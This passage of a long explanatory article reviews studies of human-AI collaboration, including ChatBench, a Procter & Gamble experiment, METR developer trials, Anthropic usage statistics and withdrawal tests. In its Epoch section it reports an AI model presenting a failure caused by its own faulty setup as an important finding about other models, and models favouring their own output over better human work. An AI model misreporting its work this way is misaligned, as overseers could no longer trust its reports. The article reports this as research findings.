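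| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| Pair | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Change from human alone when the AI was right | +6.3 | +11.3 | +24.7 |
| Change from human alone when the AI was wrong | −10.9 | −13.2 | −14.2 |

The AI was wrong on 23 items in total, and the pairs did worse than unaided people on all of them. All the gains came from items where the AI was right, so the benefit depends heavily on how often the AI is right. If people had responded the same way to an AI that was right on only 63% of the book reviews, the gains and losses would have cancelled out.

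People differed greatly in how far they followed the AI, and on the beer reviews and logic questions they varied nearly as much in this as in their general accuracy. Someone who scores high with this AI may therefore be a person who trusts AI easily and would do badly with a less accurate one. The synergy on the logic questions also may not carry over to other questions. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the 20 questions as a sample from a larger set, the estimated gain over the better member was 4.2 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 9.9. The gains on both kinds of review held up under the same kind of analysis.

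They present the losses on wrong advice as a contrast with ChatBench, where people improved even on questions the AI supposedly couldn't solve. But an AI failure means something different in the two datasets. Bansal and colleagues' participants saw a wrong answer on those 23 items, whereas ChatBench participants may have seen a right answer to a question that the AI had failed in a separate test. Advice that is always wrong can hardly help a person choose between "positive" and "negative", so losses on those items were likely even if people used good judgement. Overall, the pairs still did better than either the person or the AI alone, which they could not have done by copying the AI's answers at one fixed rate.

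Researchers could make a fairer comparison by looking only at ChatBench conversations in which the chatbot gave a wrong answer, and checking whether people did better or worse than they had alone. Part of Chang and colleagues' data suggests that the two settings are more alike than Riedl and Weidmann's contrast implies. In a pilot, people changed a wrong answer to a right one in 66 cases, and in 63 of those they ended up with the chatbot's answer, though they may have helped the chatbot reach it.

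### Working out what the AI knows

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others know, believe and intend. Riedl and Weidmann used another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, to rate people's messages to the chatbot from 0 to 5 for signs of this ability. People could earn a high rating by explaining how much they already understood, asking the chatbot to justify an answer or pointing out a mistake. Saying "hello" or "thanks" also counted as a sign.

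Higher ratings went with better results when people used AI, and this relationship was 0.65 log-odds stronger than for solo work (interval 0.02 to 1.26). The solo estimate was 0.40 (−0.16 to 0.99), so the ratings may also reflect some general ability. A narrower rating, based only on reasoning about what the AI knows and not on politeness, gave a clearer difference between AI and solo work of 1.53 (0.48 to 2.57).

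The main difficulty is that the theory-of-mind ratings come from the same messages that produced the chatbot's replies. A clear message may get a better reply whether or not its writer was thinking about what the chatbot knows. Riedl and Weidmann partly address this by rating each person on their messages about other questions. Those ratings still predicted the quality of the chatbot's replies, and more strongly after adjusting for message length, spelling and similar features. They accept that this does not prove that theory of mind caused the better replies.

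The more people's messages departed from the original question, the worse the chatbot's replies were. This predicted reply quality much more reliably than theory of mind did, with an estimate about 18 times its standard error, compared with about 5 times for theory of mind. Part of being good with this chatbot may simply have been typing out the whole question.

The ratings are fairly rough. Riedl and Weidmann asked 32 people to rate a sample of 120 conversations, and individual raters barely agreed with each other, though their averages were consistent. GPT-4.1's ratings agreed moderately with those averages. An established theory-of-mind test taken before the experiment would have given a measure that didn't depend on the messages.

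Earlier research on human teams also gives mixed support for the idea that theory of mind matters only in teamwork. Westby and Riedl (2023), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, studied 145 people who solved a problem by text chat in teams of five, without an AI teammate. Their measure of theory of mind, also based on messages, predicted both individual and team performance.

### Does better prompting count as collaboration?

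Riedl and Weidmann's definition of synergy includes skill at getting good answers from the AI. That is reasonable if the person supplies something the AI lacks, but in ChatBench people's wording often made the answers worse. Compared with GPT-4o replying freely to the full question, human-AI pairs did worse on 57% of questions and better on 15%. With Llama, they did worse on 39% and better on 44%.

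Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o had answered the same question correctly in all 50 solo attempts. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. Usually the person had asked a different question or left out something important, such as a number needed for the calculation. The ban on pasting probably made this more common than in ordinary use, though people often have problems they have never written down and so couldn't paste anyway.

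Whether a prompt involves coordination depends on how the person arrived at it. A person is coordinating if they notice that the chatbot has misunderstood the question and explain it again, but not if their first message happens to suit the chatbot, even if the score improves just as much. In about 10% of the conversations where a pair solved a question that the chatbot nearly always failed alone, the chatbot moved from a wrong or unclear answer to the right one partway through. These conversations are the best candidates for collaboration in the data, although a chatbot may also correct itself when someone just asks it to try again.

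An instruction that helps on every question, such as "explain your reasoning first", belongs in the AI-alone baseline. The person then adds something only by noticing what a particular question needs. Even that contribution may be smaller with newer AI, because current models would probably answer nearly all of these school and college questions correctly however people worded them.

Researchers could measure the value of prompting by sending each participant's first message to the same AI again and scoring the reply without further human input. If those replies were as accurate as the pairs' final answers, the later conversation and the person's judgement would have added nothing. Researchers could also send rewordings written by a program that did not know which questions the AI had failed. If these solved as many of the failed questions as people's own messages did, the gain would come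 from trying a second wording, which needs no human skill.

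## Field experiments in workplaces

Most workplace experiments compare workers with AI to workers without it and leave out the AI alone. There may be two main reasons. First, ChatBench's questions have answer keys, so researchers can score the AI alone with almost no effort, but an expert has to read each product proposal to grade it. Second, a company that runs a trial usually wants to know whether to give its staff AI, not what the AI would produce without them.

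*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) cites studies in which AI cut the time for professional writing tasks by 40% and made customer support workers 14% more productive. A well-known 2023 experiment randomly assigned management consultants to work with or without a chatbot. Experiments like these measure augmentation, which is the team's performance minus the human's alone (T − H).

### One gain, three explanations

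Suppose workers score 60 out of 100 without AI and 75 with it. At least three things could have happened:

| What the workers did | H | A | T | T − H | T − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected and built on the AI's drafts | 60 | 50 | 75 | +15 | +25 |
| Copied the AI on a random 75% of cases | 60 | 80 | 75 | +15 | −5 |
| Handed in the AI's work unchanged | 60 | 75 | 75 | +15 | 0 |

In the top row, people and AI collaborated, and the result would be far worse without either. The middle row shows partial substitution, like the random copying that could explain the hotel-review scores. The AI carried the workers in the middle row, where T − A is negative, and carried them completely in the bottom row.

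A trial without an AI-alone score yields only the 60 and the 75. More participants would make the 15-point gain more certain but would not help tell the three rows apart. Random assignment doesn't help either, because it keeps the comparison between the two groups of workers fair but provides no information about A.

A company that has already decided to keep its staff may need to know only the 15-point gain. The missing score matters when someone uses that gain to argue that the workers are still contributing.

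### Four groups at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 791 employees of Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. In one-day online workshops between May and July 2024, employees developed proposals for new products, packaging or marketing to meet a real need of their own business unit. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one commercial specialist and one from research and development (R&D). The AI groups received an hour of training in how to prompt the chatbot.

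Experts rated each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing which group it came from. The quality column below gives each group's lead over people working alone without AI, in standard deviations.

| Group | Proposals | Quality | Rated in top 10% | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 | 5.8% | 381 |
| Two people | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% | 412 |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% | 886 |
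| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% | 925 |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, which is why the researchers call the AI a teammate. The published standard errors imply a true difference between −0.09 and 0.35, so the person with AI may have done slightly worse or clearly better.

The table also shows that adding a colleague raised quality by 0.24 without AI but by only 0.02 with it. One would expect this if the AI supplied much of what the colleague used to supply. One would also expect it if the AI carried everybody who had it, because the quality of a proposal taken mostly from a chatbot should depend little on how many people are using the chatbot.

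The top-rated proposals count against that second explanation. Pairs with AI reached the top 10% about twice as often as individuals with AI (15.0% versus 7.7%), so the second person seems to have added something to the best work. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the p-value is 0.061 and the researchers say their interest in exceptional proposals emerged during the study.

None of the four groups was the AI alone, and the paper doesn't estimate what the AI would have scored by itself. The researchers could easily have filled this gap by giving the chatbot the same briefs and mixing its proposals in with the others for the experts to grade. The experts gave more than 1,650 ratings, over three per proposal, so 100 proposals from the AI would have added roughly a fifth to their work.

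Dell'Acqua and colleagues roughly divide the gain from AI into two parts. AI raised the quality of individuals' work by 0.37 but that of pairs by only about 0.15. They suggest that 0.15, or 40% of the individual gain, comes from AI helping with work that teammates don't usually share, and that the other 60% comes from AI doing what a human teammate would do. They present this split as only indicative. The 0.15 is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.24), and given the published standard errors it could be as high as 0.40, which would leave none of the gain to attribute to AI replacing a teammate. The same split would also appear if the AI determined the quality of the work in both groups, because pairs started from a higher level.

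Length may also have affected the ratings, since proposals made with AI were more than twice as long. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found no relationship between length and rating among people without AI, and concluded that the experts were not just rewarding longer text. But proposals without AI averaged about 400 words, so this comparison can't show how the experts responded to an extra 500. The researchers' stronger evidence is that AI had already improved the short list of ideas that people wrote before developing one of them.

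### Specialists who start to sound alike

Without AI, R&D staff working alone proposed more technical solutions and commercial staff proposed more market-oriented ones. The difference disappeared when they used AI. The researchers take this to mean that AI gives people access to expertise outside their field.

Two specialists who copied from the same chatbot would also become more alike, whether or not they learned anything from each other's fields. One of the paper's endnotes slightly supports this reading, because proposals made with AI were more similar to each other in meaning. An AI-alone group would have helped test this too. If the chatbot's own proposals were about as technical as those of everyone who used it, the specialists had probably shifted to match the AI. A clear difference would suggest that they had combined its knowledge with their own.

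Pairs without AI tended to submit proposals that were either technical or commercial, perhaps because one member dominated. Pairs with AI submitted more proposals that fell in between. A measure of how strongly the proposals split into two groups was 0.564 without AI and 0.482 with it. A flat distribution would score 0.556, so the split was not very pronounced even without AI.

The study also compares people who regularly develop new products with those who rarely do. Without AI, the two groups scored almost the same when they worked alone (−0.01 and 0.01), so there was hardly any gap for AI to close. These scores do not match the claim by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that the less experienced people did relatively poorly alone. The results do support their claim that AI brought less experienced people up to the level of pairs that included an experienced colleague. Both scored about 0.32, so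 AI helped less experienced people roughly as much as an experienced partner did. Experienced people gained slightly more from AI (0.43 against 0.32).

### Better ideas and worse choices

Every participant or pair wrote five ideas, then chose one and developed it, which let the researchers look at each stage separately. AI raised the average quality of the five ideas, while the gap between the best and the worst stayed about the same. Pairs without AI chose their highest-rated idea about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% in the two AI groups. The ideas chosen with AI were still better overall because the whole list was better.

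Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that AI mainly improves the ideas and that human judgment remains valuable for selecting among them. A simple calculation can estimate how much selection could add, assuming that the quality of the five ideas is normally distributed and that someone who misses the best one picks at random from the other four. Picking the best idea 20% of the time, which is pure chance, adds nothing to average quality. Picking it 37% of the time adds about 0.25 standard deviations, and 50% adds about 0.44. So even the AI groups chose much better than chance, but the drop from 50% to 37% lowered the average quality of their choices by about 0.19 standard deviations. The real values are probably smaller, because the top-rated idea is partly the one the raters happened to like.

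This is only indirect evidence for human judgment. Nobody tested how often the AI would have picked the best idea. The researchers don't know whether people in the AI groups chose for themselves or asked the chatbot, so the 37% could reflect either's judgment. They suggest that the chatbot's tendency to agree may have made people less critical, or that people knew ideas less well when AI had helped to write them. The AI-assisted ideas may also have been harder to tell apart for reasons that the distance between best and worst doesn't capture.

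Researchers could use the existing data to partly test whether people need to do the selecting. Each list has five ideas with expert ratings, so they could ask an AI to choose from every list and count how often it picks the top-rated idea. If it did so 60% of the time, the case for leaving selection to people would be weak. The researchers had an AI grade the final proposals as a check, and its grades led to the same conclusions as the experts' grades. That makes an AI selector plausible, although ranking groups correctly on average is easier than finding the best of one person's five ideas.

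### People paired with AI agents

Ju and Aral built a shared online workspace in which an AI agent can do everything a person can, including sending messages, editing text, and choosing or generating pictures, whereas the chatbot at Procter & Gamble only answered prompts. They recruited 2,234 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and randomly assigned each to work with another person or with an AI agent. The teams made 11,024 advertisements for a think tank's annual report. People outside the experiment rated the ads, and the researchers then ran them on X, where they appeared about 4.9 million times. Only the test of the ads took place in the field, since the collaboration was among paid online participants.

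Human-AI teams produced 50% more ads per worker than human-human teams. If the AI does not count as a worker, a human-AI team has one worker and a human-human team has two, so the human-AI team made 1.5 ads for every 2 from the human-human team. On that count, replacing a person with the agent halved the number of people a team needed and lowered its output by about a quarter.

The experiment assigned nobody to work alone, so it can't show augmentation either. A person working alone might also have made 1.5 ads in that time, because they had no partner to consult. In that case, the AI added nothing to the quantity, and the 50% gain measures how much two people slow each other down. It seems unlikely that the agent contributed so little, since its teams produced better text, but the reported gain doesn't rule it out.

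Human-AI teams wrote better text, while human-human teams produced better images. Ju and Aral connect this to the "jagged frontier", a term from the 2023 consultant experiment for how AI does well at some tasks and badly at others that may look similar. On X, ads with better text got more clicks and their readers spent longer on the report, while ads with better images had a lower cost per click. These effects offset each other, so the two kinds of team had similar results overall. The human-AI teams' ads also resembled each other more than the human-human teams' ads did.

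People with an AI partner sent 62% more messages than people with a human partner, and more of those messages were about the task and fewer were social. They delegated 17% more of the work and made 62% fewer direct edits to the text. They had moved from writing to giving instructions. This is coordination in the sense used here, because the agent acted on those instructions.

It is harder to say whether the instructions improved the ads. Teams that delegated more had better text but not better images. Substitution could explain this if the agent wrote better than most participants but was no better at choosing pictures. Task-focused messages were also associated with better ads, which suggests that people's guidance helped, but people who give clear instructions may also have better taste in advertising. Ju and Aral randomised who had an AI partner, not how much participants delegated or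 what they wrote, so these links may not be causal.

The agent could perform every action in the workspace, so it could have made ads without a partner. Comparing those ads with the ones made with a partner would show whether, and by how much, the additional messages improved the ads.

### Larger teams in a university laboratory

*Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong, 2024) reports an experiment with larger teams, held in a behavioural laboratory rather than a workplace. The researchers formed 122 teams of three to five from 435 working professionals and students. Each team wrote a series of careers articles for students and a digital strategy for a retail chain. Some teams had no AI, some shared one ChatGPT access point, and in others every member had their own.

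Average quality on a ten-point scale was 5.59 for teams without AI, 5.99 for teams with one ChatGPT access point and 5.97 for teams with several, so one access point helped but extra ones brought no further gain on average. Teams with several were more likely to do either very well or very badly. They tended to do better when one or two members did most of the work with ChatGPT, although the researchers did not assign teams to work that way.

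There may have been no further gain because several conversations with ChatGPT are hard to combine. Or ChatGPT may have contributed much the same thing to each conversation, so a second copy would have little to add. The scores don't distinguish these explanations.

A second experiment gave the same tasks to 139 people who each worked alone with ChatGPT. Overall, they finished faster and scored lower than teams without AI. The paper's summary reports that they matched those teams, but this was true only of people who spent about as long on the tasks as the teams did. People who chose to spend longer may have been more motivated, so the matched comparison probably overstates how well the typical person does with AI. The 139 were also a separate group, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to work alone or in a team.

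Individuals with ChatGPT scored lower than teams with ChatGPT, even when they spent similar time. If the AI alone had determined the scores, the number of people should not have mattered, so this is some evidence that people contributed to these tasks. At Procter & Gamble, by contrast, a second person added almost nothing to average quality once AI was available. The larger teams in this experiment may explain the difference, since four people working for an hour put in four hours of labour.

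Li and colleagues also note that AI explained only 2% to 4% of the variation in their teams' results, compared with more than 20% to 60% of the variation in individual productivity in two earlier studies, one of them the consultant experiment. So gains for individuals don't reliably predict gains for teams.

### How much AI text survives

When a study has no AI-alone group, researchers can still look for traces of the AI in the finished work. Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured *retention*, the share of sentences in a proposal that were at least 90% similar to something the chatbot wrote, excluding sentences that first appeared in the person's own prompt. Many participants had retention above 75%, while a smaller but noticeable group had none.

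High retention makes it more plausible that the AI carried the team. A person who sends one prompt and hands in the reply unchanged has 100% retention, and their score is the AI's score for that prompt. But retention measures who wrote the sentences, which is not always who had the idea. An engineer might describe a toothbrush that changes colour when it wears out and have the chatbot turn that into five polished sentences. Retention would be near 100%, even though the engineer had the idea. A marketer might take an idea from the chatbot and write it up from scratch, and retention would be zero.

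Comparing the ratings of people with high and low retention wouldn't solve the problem, because people choose how much of the AI's text to keep and may keep more when the AI has done well. High retention would then be correlated with good proposals even if keeping the text had not made them better.

A better test would use the saved conversations. Researchers could take the first complete proposal the chatbot wrote in each one and have experts grade it alongside the final version. The difference in grades would show what the person's later questions, corrections and editing added. It would miss whatever the person had put into the first prompt, so the first proposal's grade would still not be a true measure of the AI working alone.

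Clever prompting may have mattered little at Procter & Gamble. The researchers gave everyone with AI a set of recommended prompts, but only 38% used them, and the others did equally well. Dell'Acqua and colleagues take this as a sign that people found their own ways of working with the AI, but it could also mean that the chatbot gave similarly good answers however people asked.

### Giving people AI at only some stages

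Another remedy is to randomise the stages at which people can use AI. In a task like the one at Procter & Gamble, some people would have AI only while they wrote ideas, some only while they chose among them, some at both stages and some at neither. Everyone would then develop the chosen idea under the same conditions.

The 50% and 37% figures came from different lists of ideas, so we can't tell whether AI made people worse at choosing or made the choice harder. To find out, an experiment could have two groups write ideas with AI, then remove one group's access before they choose. The lists would be comparable, so any difference in selection would come from having AI while choosing.

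Randomising which stages get AI help still measures only augmentation, one stage at a time. To find out whether the person is needed at a stage, researchers have to include a group in which the AI does that stage alone, for instance by choosing from a list that a person wrote. Researchers also can't simply add up the gains from separate stages, because the stages can depend on each other. The best idea for an employee to develop with AI may not be the best one to develop without it, just as the best move in the chess simulation depended on who would play the rest of the game.

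### Grading the AI's own work

The most direct way to tell collaboration apart from an AI that carries the team is to have the AI do the same tasks alone and grade its work by the same standard. Several research groups have graded AI-only work on realistic tasks, but mostly without comparing it with the work of human-AI teams.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and collected more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's work on them from workers who knew the tasks. According to MIT Sloan, the AI's unedited work was at least minimally sufficient on roughly 50% to 75% of text-based tasks. Fortune (2026) puts the figure at about 65% for late 2025 and reports that the chance of earning the top grade, "superior", never exceeded 50%, which it takes as a sign that replacing people would often fail on complicated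 work. But these results don't include grades for people on the same tasks, and many competent workers would also fall short of "superior" on half of their work.

The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and evaluators judge the AI's work against what a paid professional delivered. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index first appeared. On the rest, replacing the professional with the AI would have lowered the quality of the work. The index compares the AI's work with the professional's, so it doesn't measure how well a professional using Fable 5 would have done.

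In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six models 11 of its own work tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

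The failures often came from poor judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about those models, even though its own setup had caused the problem. Hong and colleagues also caution that meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't mean doing 65% of the work, because the requirements met may have been the easier ones.

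In November 2026, Hong evaluated newer models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and again found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch would expect of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Benchmark results are therefore an unreliable substitute for an AI-alone score on the actual work. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to doubt that AI could take over selecting ideas when its own compete with people's.

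When an Epoch employee hands in acceptable work made with AI, these grades imply that the AI did not carry the employee in the strict sense, because the AI alone would have fallen short. The grades don't show whether the employee spent five minutes fixing one mistake or redid most of the work. They also don't show whether the employee was better or faster with AI than without it, since Epoch did not test people in either condition. The human standard of 100% is what Epoch asks of its staff, and actual employees might miss some requirements too.

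The choice of tasks also affects the result. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing a task that the AI can do makes it more likely that the AI will fail all the remaining ones. Similarly, the programming study found synergy on tasks that its researchers had chosen because AI failed them. An employee who asks for one of those charts and passes it on unchanged is being carried by the AI, even if their judgment is essential to the research article that includes the chart.

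## Usage records, self-reports and tests without the AI

Having experts grade the AI's own work takes time and money, so most public claims about augmentation rely on cheaper evidence. AI companies publish statistics on how people use their products, and workers report in surveys how much AI helps them. Neither source measures how well people do the same work without AI, so workers answering the surveys have to guess.

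### Automation and augmentation in the Economic Index

The Economic Index is a series of reports from Anthropic on what people do with Claude. A classifier sorts a sample of conversations by how the user and Claude interact. In the June 2026 report, *automation* covers directive conversations, such as a request to translate a document, and feedback loops, such as a request to edit an email followed by a request to make it more casual. Anthropic explained in an earlier report that conversations count as *augmentation* when the user learns, iterates on a task or gets feedback from Claude.

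Conversations on the Claude.ai website have stayed close to evenly split between automation and augmentation. Automation was slightly ahead in Anthropic's September 2025 report. In data from November 2025, Anthropic classified 52% of conversations as augmentation and 45% as automation, and the trade publication PPC Land reports 53% augmentation for February 2026. The main text of the June report has no newer overall split. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude mostly automate. In the September 2025 report, Anthropic classified 77% of their use as automation.

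Anthropic's March 2026 report defines augmentation as collaborative interaction in which the AI complements the user. That sounds like a claim about results, but the classifier sees only the conversation. It has no solo or joint scores, so the 53% can't show how often people did better with Claude than without it. Three invented conversations show how far the label can be from the question of who produced the result:

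| Conversation | Label | Who produced the result |
|---|---|---|
| A novelist has Claude translate a finished chapter | Automation | The novelist wrote the story, Claude the translation |
| A pupil asks Claude to explain each step of an exercise, then copies out the answers | Augmentation | Claude |
| A manager has Claude write an email, then asks for a friendlier version | Automation | Mostly Claude |

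The product people use also affects how they interact. In the June report, the median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median session that produced one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a single human prompt, although the requests were similar. The long chat is more likely to count as augmentation, even if both articles are equally good and Claude could have written either alone.

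Anthropic also found that conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those from the worst-paid third, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn. Anthropic suggests that if people stay involved in the most valuable tasks, the pattern looks more like augmenting labour than displacing it. But the number of turns measures involvement, which may not improve the result. People also take extra turns when their first request leaves out something important, as many did in ChatBench.

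### The share of code that AI writes

The share of code written by AI is another popular statistic. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI, put Claude Code's share of commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub at about 4% in February 2026. Such a figure is useful for tracking adoption, but it is very weak evidence of whether the programmers were needed.

Suppose an AI agent writes 1,900 lines of a company's payroll program and a person writes the other 100, or 5%. The score is the percentage of payslips the program gets right.

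The person's 100 lines might contain the overtime rules, which the company agreed with its staff but never wrote down. Without those lines, the program would be right only for the 60% of staff who never work overtime. Or the lines might be a settings screen that the agent would have written just as well.

| The person's 5% | AI alone (A) | Team (T) | T − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtime rules | 60 | 100 | +40 |
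| Settings screen | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If the person had instead told the agent the overtime rules in a message and written no code, the AI's share would have been 100%, and T − A would still have been 40. The share also depends on how verbose the AI's code is. If the agent had used 3,800 lines for the same work, its share would have risen from 95% to 97% without any change in what either of them contributed.

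Records that cover the rest of the job are more informative than a count of lines of code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. They compared how work changed as firms adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the gain did not fully carry over into finished software. With agents, reviews took longer, more changes needed revision and reviewers wrote more comments. Some of the human work had moved from writing code to checking it, which a line count does not show.

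The same thing seems to be happening at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Code per person went up, and individual employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. But even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. If they read only part of it, their contribution depends heavily on whether they choose the right part, which can't be measured by counting hours worked or lines of code.

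### What people believe about their own gains

Workers can misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR studied 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%).

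The developers' estimates were off by about 40 percentage points, and they even got the direction of the effect wrong. One likely reason is that a developer does each task only once, so after finishing it with AI, they have to imagine how long it would have taken without it.

The slowdown result is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025. In that trial, ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new developers took 4% less. Both intervals include zero (38% less to 9% more, and 15% less to 9% more).

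METR considers even these results unreliable, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed.

Keeping even a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large gain from AI. For example, a developer might have nine tasks that each take 5 hours alone and 4.8 with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours alone and 2 with AI. Over all ten, AI cuts the total time by 30%, from 65 hours to 45.2. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is 4%.

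METR has since piloted a design that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This measures how much a better model helps people who already use AI. It can't show augmentation, because the design doesn't measure H and the speed-up could come entirely from what the newer model does by itself.

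Surveys are much cheaper. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median worker reported being 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but adds little to the project.

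These answers were fairly consistent with each other but may still be inaccurate. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic or may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts could also be over-represented.

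In a February 2026 analysis, a METR researcher tried using records instead of people's estimates. From transcripts of seven colleagues' Claude Code sessions, the researcher estimated that AI had made the recorded tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster. The researcher treats this as a soft upper limit on the real benefit and believes the overall productivity gain was substantially lower. The transcripts cover only tasks people chose to do with AI.

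Anthropic's survey has the same weakness on a larger scale. Among about 9,700 Claude users, 86% reported gains in speed, 82% in the scope of their work and 69% in its quality. The respondents had chosen Claude and kept using it, so people it had slowed down would be less likely to be included.

People also misjudge their results and their own part in them. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people answer 20 logic questions from a law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. The participants scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population without AI, but they overestimated their scores by about 4 points. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), Zindulka, Goller and colleagues had 184 people produce ideas and develop them in writing, sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, people were worst at remembering whether AI had been involved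 when it had supplied only the idea or only the text. A reliable account of who did what would be most useful in those mixed cases.

### Testing people after taking the AI away

In a **withdrawal test**, some people work with AI for a while and others work without it. Everyone then takes a test alone. This compares the two groups' later values of H, so it measures lasting skill and doesn't involve T or A.

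*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. In each of four sessions, pupils practised mathematics problems and then took an exam on the same material without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutor version that gave hints, or with only their books and notes. These were the two AI groups' results relative to the pupils who had no AI:

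| Practised with | Practice grades | Exam grades |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | +48% | −17% |
| Tutor version | +127% | No clear difference |

The tutor version more than doubled practice grades but did not measurably improve what pupils could do alone. Someone who saw only the practice results would have expected large gains in learning from both systems. Pupils with the plain chatbot also misjudged their learning, since they did not think they had learned less. The tutor had an advantage during practice because its instructions included the correct solutions, while the plain chatbot got the problems right only about half the time.

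Adults can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report an experiment at Anthropic in which 52 programmers worked on two tasks to learn Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write complete solutions to both tasks. On a later quiz without AI, that half averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

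How much people learned was correlated with how they used the assistant. Those who delegated the coding to it averaged below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked for explanations or worked through the concepts themselves averaged 65% or more. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable programmers may simply have asked more questions.

Practice with AI can also improve solo skill. In *Learning not cheating* (2025), Lira, Rogers and colleagues randomly assigned people to practise writing cover letters with or without AI. A day later, with no AI available, those who had practised with it wrote better letters, although they had put in less effort. In a second experiment, people who saw an AI-written letter but could not edit it did as well as those who had practised with the tool. Good examples were apparently enough to teach them, so a person can pass a withdrawal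 test without having collaborated with the AI.

Failing a test without the AI doesn't show that the earlier work lacked collaboration. A songwriter who spends ten years with a composer may get worse at writing tunes because the composer always writes them, but their songs can still need both of them. In the bird task, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Suppose that after a year with the AI, people scored only 76% alone while the pair still scored 90%. They would have failed the test, but the pair would still be 14 points better than people alone and 17 better than the AI alone.

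People who lose skill would do worse whenever the AI was unavailable. They might also become worse at noticing its mistakes, which would eventually lower the pair's score. An experiment needs to run long enough to detect this loss. An exam straight after practice can show whether someone learned a new skill, but not whether an expert with twenty years' experience would lose an old one.

### Credit for mathematical proofs

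Mathematicians now have to divide credit for joint results in public, and careers and prizes depend on how they do it. In *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026), Quanta Magazine reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions by late November. Abrishami, in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share was 4% in April. In August, 6% of all papers credited AI with a substantial research contribution, so about three-quarters of the 25% that disclosed AI use credited it with something smaller.

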